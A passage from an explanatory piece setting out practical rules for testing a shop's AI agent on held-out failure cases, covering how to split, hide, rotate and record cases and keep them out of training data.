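With so few cases, replacing them regularly will protect the shop more than a sophisticated scoring method will. The following rules are practical advice based on the results above, and no experiment has tested them together.

- **Divide the cases before anyone works on a repair.** If five incidents share a cause, the engineers can work from two of them and hide the other three. Near-identical requests should stay on the same side, because otherwise a repair that fits one will automatically pass its hidden copy.
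- **Give the hidden cases to someone who isn't editing the agent.** That person should tell the engineers only whether the version met a limit that the team set in advance. A serious failure, such as a double payment, is an exception, because the engineers need the trace to fix it.
- **Move a case to the known suite as soon as an engineer has seen its trace.** From then on, it can only catch the return of the old mistake.
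- **Record every run on the hidden cases, including those of rejected versions.** A score of 90% is better evidence from the only candidate than from the best of 20.
- **Replace hidden cases on a schedule.** The shop could swap out a third of them each month for recent failures of both versions. It should run the old and new versions on every new batch, because otherwise it could mistake a harder batch for a regression.
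- **Keep one set for a single final test.** Zhang does this in AgentDevel. If the shop dislikes the result and revises the agent, it needs a new set.
- **Keep the cases out of training data.** OpenAI recommends password protection for published tests, and strict filtering by canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that developers can search for and remove before training. It also recommends tests that experts write privately.

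A small team may not have enough failures to follow all of these rules. If it collects only ten usable failures a month, it should probably hide half of them and wait several months before claiming that a repair generalizes. Five hidden cases can reveal a repair that doesn't work at all, but passing all five is weak evidence of a high pass rate.
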